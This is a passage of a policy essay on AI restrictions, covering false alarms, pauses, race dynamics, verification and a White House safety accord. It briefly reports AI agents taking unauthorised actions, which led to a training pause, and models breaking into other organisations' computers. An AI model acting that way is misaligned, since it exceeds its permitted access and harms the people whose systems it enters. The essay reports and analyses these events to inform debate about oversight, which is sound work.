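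The June order came quickly but without a clear standard. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" that year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No public evidence connects that dispute to the order, but suspicions of a link are hard to dispel because the order was unexplained. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on added ability.

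The government kept restricting releases without publishing its criteria. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August and then declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the June mistake, if it was one, has led to better rules.

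### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents took unauthorised actions, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Anthropic was responding to observed misbehaviour, so people who want rules to follow evidence could easily support the pause.

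The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is different because it postpones the pretraining of a model that does not yet exist, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic wants the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company has moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to projects that include alignment. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the results by January.

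Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether it was really a pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time and chips on post-training them anyway. Another replied that faking such a public promise would be risky, because an employee could expose it.

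The case is too recent to judge. A safe next model would not show that the delay helped, since the model might have been safe without it. A list from Anthropic of what it fixed between November and January, with test results from before and after, would be more useful evidence. Extending the delay would also show that the company's standard could postpone a release when the work was not finished.

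### Comparing the seven cases

| Case | Main fear | Restriction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news and spam | Release in stages over nine months | Students copied it; OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse | False alarm, at low cost |
| Open letter, 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | None, as no leading company paused | Much stronger models followed without catastrophe | Premature; its long-run warning is still open |
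| Limits on open weights, 2023–24 | Misuse that nobody could undo | None, as the NTIA preferred to monitor | Stronger open models followed without catastrophe | False alarm about the models of that time |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help for novices making weapons | Filters and tighter security | No known attack | Cannot be judged |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attacks on critical software | Access for selected companies | Companies repaired flaws; similar abilities soon appeared elsewhere | Timely |
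| Export controls, June 2026 | Users bypassing safeguards | Both models off the market, Fable 5 for 19 days | Weaker models could do the same things | False alarm, on public evidence |
| Anthropic's delay, late 2026 | A stronger model without adequate security or alignment | At least six weeks' delay in pretraining | Still under way | Too early to judge |

A false alarm here means a warning of harm that would not have happened even without the restriction. Raising one can still be the right decision. Suppose a $1 precaution reliably prevents a disaster that would cost $100. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the chance is 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms will be false, yet each precaution saves $4 on average. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people tolerate a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast if it will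 also react to a fire.

The principle justifies GPT-2's staged release much more easily than a ban on open weights. A precaution that does half as much harm as the disaster it would prevent is justified only if the chance of disaster exceeds 50%, in which case fewer than half of the warnings should be false alarms. Several false alarms are therefore compatible with good judgement about minor precautions, but would be strong evidence of poor judgement about burdensome ones. The two most sweeping proposals in the table never took effect.

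Mythos Preview stands out because Anthropic had a finding about what the model could do, an outside institute had tested part of that finding, and someone had specific work to do with the extra time. The Commerce Department also had a finding, but it apparently lacked a comparison with weaker models. Anthropic ran that comparison within days. Seven cases that differ in who acted and why are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that officials should ask for this comparison before they withdraw a model from the market.

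### Why success is hard to see

When a restriction prevents a disaster, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger. With the millennium bug, for example, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have misread the year 2000. Very little failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a quiet year should change somebody's mind. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that a model is dangerous or safe, where "dangerous" means a 30% chance of a visible disaster in a year of unrestricted use. If nobody restricts the model and nothing happens, the probability that it was dangerous falls to

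0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 41%

Now suppose a restriction removes nine tenths of the risk, so that a dangerous model has only a 3% chance of causing a disaster. After a year without a disaster, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 49%. The restriction makes people safer, but it also means they learn little from the absence of a disaster.

This is why the table's verdicts are firmer for open weights than for Opus 4. Llama 3 circulated freely, so its record is evidence of how dangerous it was. Opus 4's clean record reflects its filters as well as the model itself, so it doesn't prove either that the filters worked or that they were unnecessary.

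Researchers can still find indirect evidence. They can count the attempts that a safeguard blocked, and test in a laboratory what the same people could have done with an unfiltered model. They can also look at places or companies without the restriction, or watch whether the harm begins when a restriction ends. Fable 5's return is a poor test of this last kind because the version that came back had a new filter. Project Glasswing is easier to assess than most precautions because researchers can count the repaired flaws and grade them by how much damage an attacker could have done with them.

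None of these methods works well for loss of control, because nobody can safely stage it as a test. If a pause did prevent extinction, its supporters would have no way to prove to critics that it had been necessary.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm wastes the resources spent on precautions and makes people less willing to believe the next warning. Seven years after GPT-2, The Decoder and Marcus both compared Mythos Preview to it. The Decoder described the new warning as backed by real evidence, but Marcus presented both warnings as the same routine.

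Some loss of trust after false alarms is rational. Suppose listeners think a warner is equally likely to be good, with 30% of warnings correct, or poor, with 5% correct. The first warning then has a 17.5% chance of being right. After three false alarms, the probability that the warner is good falls from 50% to about 29%, and the chance that the next warning is right falls to about 12%. A government that acts only when the chance is at least 15% would have acted on the first warning but will ignore the fourth, which could do great harm if the fourth correctly predicts a catastrophe.

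Trust falls further when the people giving the warning profit from it. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its fixed costs and start-ups could not. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Others believe the warning but object to what the company does about it. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, the day before Anthropic went public in November, critics published a statement about the risks it was taking, and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

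Warnings are more convincing when those who make them give something up. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, and the six-week delay could reduce its lead. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The shares were newly listed and may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it might seem.

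OpenAI's conduct in 2019 shows how an organization can limit the damage to its credibility when a warning proves partly wrong. It admitted its doubts at the start, promised to discuss the decision publicly in six months, published what its monitoring found, and acknowledged that part of the threat was less immediate than it had believed. The publicity hurt its credibility more than the restriction did. The 2023 letter, by contrast, named no result that would have shown it was wrong, so readers could not tell a failed prediction from one that had yet to come true.

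### Why the next alarm may still be right

The calculation above assumes that each warning is as likely to be right as the last. That is reasonable for repeated forecasts of rain, but AI warnings concern models that keep getting more capable. GPT-2 could not reliably write a convincing page, while Mythos Preview could find flaws that human experts had missed. A false alarm about a weak model is evidence about that model and the person who raised the alarm, but only slight evidence about a much stronger model.

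In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use language models for deception on a large scale. It was wrong about GPT-2, the model it had then. Someone who dismissed such fears as baseless would have been right for a few years, but not by 2026, when Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although nobody had good figures on how common it was.

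People can only look back on false warnings of extinction, because nobody would survive a correct one. They would therefore see the same record of failed warnings whether the danger was large or small, until the disaster happened. But if the gradualists are right, smaller disasters and near misses would come first, and people would survive to count those as evidence. The attack on Hugging Face may be one such event, though a single incident cannot show a trend.

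The seven cases justify asking more of people who raise alarms, especially those who want costly restrictions, but they don't justify assuming that the next alarm is false. A regulator assessing a warning about a 2027 model would learn more from comparing that model's abilities with those of Mythos Preview than from counting earlier warnings that failed.

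## What restriction costs and whether it would hold

Even if the next alarm is justified, restricting AI may be the wrong response. The rest of the fifth premise is that a restriction reduces the danger enough to outweigh the harm it does. A restriction might not reduce the danger at all if a rival builds the same model a few months later, and could increase it if the rival is less careful.

### Two states and a moratorium

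Many critics of a pause argue that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using a game-theory model of two states trying to build superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Each state either races or pauses, which here means halting for a time to make its system as safe as possible. A system from a state that paused is always safe. A system from a state that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which harms both states equally. A state's average payoff is

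p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where p is its chance of winning, s is the chance that its own system is safe, and r is the chance that its rival's is. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.

The table gives the payoffs for two equally strong states when the loser gets nothing and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

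| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, each state does better by racing, and both end up with a payoff of 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they could have had by pausing. If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, each state does best by copying the other, so either a mutual pause or a mutual race would last. If it is ten times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. The best strategy changes at about 1.6 times and again at about 8.9 times.

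A large lead changes each state's best choice. Suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both paused or both raced, and C is 2. The leader should then pause even if its rival races, while the weaker state should race because that is its only real chance of winning. Opponents of an American pause fear roughly this outcome.

The results are sensitive to how dangerous governments think racing is. If a government put the risk at 1% instead of 15%, with the same gain in speed, a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as winning is good before a mutual pause between equals was stable. The results also assume that pausing removes the risk entirely. If it cut the risk only to 5%, the lower turning point would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.

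Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly think losing control of AI would do serious harm. They cite expert warnings, American opinion polls, and official steps such as the founding of AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. They offer little evidence that the Chinese government shares this view, and a moratorium would need its agreement.

### Telling whether a rival has stopped

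Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model, but they accept that a lack of verification could prevent a moratorium that suited both sides. Their formulas imply that a government needs more reliable verification if it fears a catastrophe less, which corresponds to a lower C. With C at 4, one of two equal states should pause if it is at least 31% confident that the other will. With C at 2, it needs to be at least 79% confident.

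A ban on very large training runs would be easier to check than a rule that companies use a quarter of their computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that computing power is easy to detect and measure, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Safety research is harder to distinguish from research on new abilities, and some work is both.

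Amodei considers outside evaluators with employee-like access the key to verifying any agreement on the pace of AI development. That might work among American companies, but China and the United States seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors such access. In November he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but neither government could use it to verify that the other had stopped training.

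### Why one company's restraint achieves little

Companies in the same country face a similar problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership but share the danger. The model starts from the same full-speed scenario as Gan's work on timing.

| What the companies do | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
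| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One almost stops research and the others respond | Differs by company | 57% |
| All follow a common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule, with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

When one company almost stops, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls by only about a quarter as much as it would if the same limit applied to everyone. Even a common rule would leave most of the danger in place if it had to end within about a year, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up.

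Gan attributes most of the haste to the contest for leadership and less, in the main scenario, to racing companies ignoring the harm their speed does to one another. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the two causes are closer in importance, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how such a race could arise, but it is not evidence that real companies behave this way.

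Gan assumes that a common rule binds everyone and does not model how a regulator would catch cheating. A company that secretly sped up would still improve its chances of winning. Gan also describes two related models from 2026. In the first, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies choose only once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, so nobody can respond later to a rival that cheats. Splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed. In the second, Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies have more trouble keeping to a slow pace when they can hide what their AI systems can do.

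Amodei is more hopeful about a company acting alone. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts good recruits because of it, and leads its rivals to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He also admits that this works best when the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The mechanism is plausible for publishing a risk report or giving evaluators access, but less so for slowing down, because a rival can profit by not slowing down too.

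### Progress stored up during a pause

Larsen and colleagues worry that companies would accumulate unused progress under a perplexity limit. The same concern applies to any limit that is eventually lifted. Companies can stockpile chips as well as methods during a pause, so it may delay dangerous models by much less than it appears to.

Gan's equations can be used to calculate the part due to chips. Computing power doubles every six months whether or not companies are training models, so after a year's pause they have four times as much, which doubles the speed of research. Work that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11, so the pause delays the final system by only about five months.

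The usual reply is that safety knowledge accumulates too. In the same equations, a one-year pause at the start, with only ordinary safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 52%. If companies had to resume at their old pace instead of using the stored chips, the risk would be 40%. The 40% figure is a guess by the AI Futures Project that Gan built into the model, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages.

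Progress stored up during a pause is therefore a good argument for a rule about how the pause ends, such as a limit on how fast companies may scale up afterwards, but a weaker argument against pausing at all. Companies that expected such a limit might buy fewer chips during the pause. Stored methods would be harder to control, because a thief or defector could take them out of the company.

### Fixed costs and small companies

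David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some support, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. VandeHei and Allen also quote his objection that Amodei's plan could not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

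California responded by exempting smaller companies from most duties. A developer just above the state's $500 million line would pay 4% of its revenue in this example. But safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and adapt, often with few safeguards, and an exemption for small developers would not cover many of these models. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring full tests of a powerful base model and much lighter tests of the products that other businesses build on it.

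A cap on the ability of new models stops the leading companies first and lets the others catch up, whereas rules that impose fixed costs favor the largest companies. In Gan's model, a race between two companies lasts about 28 months and carries a 53% risk, while a race among four lasts less than 15 months and carries an 81% risk. A rule that drove companies out of the race might therefore make it safer while leaving fewer companies in control of a very powerful technology.

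Agreements among competitors also raise questions under antitrust law, which forbids collusion. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination on the pace of development would need government support. A law that set the pace directly would avoid private bargaining between rivals, and legislators could write it so that it didn't cover prices or customers.

### How much surveillance a ban would need

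Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that at a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest AI training runs. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, later said on the same panel that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

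A short pause of this kind would need fairly little surveillance. The biggest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors could watch only a small number of data centres. But if better methods cut the computing power a model needs by two-thirds each year, one that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch every group of chips that size, including many in universities and ordinary businesses. The draft treaty that requires monitoring of groups of more than 16 chips already goes further. Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two but strong against a permanent ban.

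### Who sets the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks AI companies should not be the ones to decide how fast they develop AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He mainly criticizes the plan to place outside evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without government enforcement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

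Pay is one reason it is hard to keep evaluators independent. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If Anthropic's investors fund higher salaries for evaluators, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Legislation would largely meet Karpf's demand for government force, but it would not settle his worry about the evaluators' independence. For that, a regulator could charge the companies a fee, hire the evaluators itself and stop them from joining a company they had recently inspected. It could also decide what the public sees, rather than leave that to the company, as happened when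 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The White House accord

Twelve days after Karpf's article appeared, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that developers of frontier models should set up:

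- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says each company will "partner with" its auditor, which seems to let companies choose their own. Nothing requires a company to publish the audit results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, though The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back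 data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that report is accurate, an internal team is useful only if someone can make executives listen, and the accord leaves that to the company's own board.

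The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that without one, if every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would cancel part of the gain by racing faster. With a common limit on research as well, the estimate falls to about 4%.

By early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised before the accord. The signatories accepted that legislation might eventually make sense, but a law that copied the four layers would still let each company go as fast as it liked.

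### Delayed cures

The most painful effect of slowing down may be a delay in medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would mean many more deaths, given Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He also said that most leading companies apart from Google have very few people working on healthcare, in some cases one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. That weakens the claim that they are racing mainly to cure disease. Medicine could still lose from a restriction, though, because hospitals and drug companies can use general models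 built for programmers.

The loss from a pause depends on how much medical progress has to wait for stronger general models. Bostrom's rough rule, that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 2.5 percentage points, assumes that almost all of it must wait. If existing and narrow models could provide nine tenths of the benefit on time, the delay would need to cut the risk by only about a quarter of a point. Nobody knows the share, but a government could reduce the loss by funding medical uses of the models it still allowed.

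### The restrictions that hold up best

Compulsory testing withstands these objections better than any other restriction. It delays a safe model only for as long as the tests take, so it does little to help rivals or harm patients. Inspectors need to visit only the companies that train the most powerful models. Extending the tests to internal use would add some delay but would cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face. However, testing does not slow a race much, and it needs evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay directly.

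Limited access also works fairly well, because hospitals and security teams can use a new model while the public waits, and the developer still earns something from it. The danger is favouritism, since whoever chooses the approved users gives them an advantage over their competitors.

Developers abroad can more easily undermine a ban on open release. If one of them publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a ban at home barely hinders attackers and sends more customers to the companies that sell access. The ban makes most sense for a model well ahead of anything people can already download.

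Limits on the pace of AI development could hold for a while if they bound every leading company in the country and ended before a foreign rival caught up. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check than a limit on how staff use a new model. The rules would also have to control how fast companies sped up again afterward, or the companies would make up much of the lost time within months.

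An indefinite ban on training fares worst because it would delay the most benefits and require more surveillance every year as training methods improved. Someone who accepts the highest estimates of the danger may still think the ban is justified, but without China's participation it would mostly change which country built the dangerous system.
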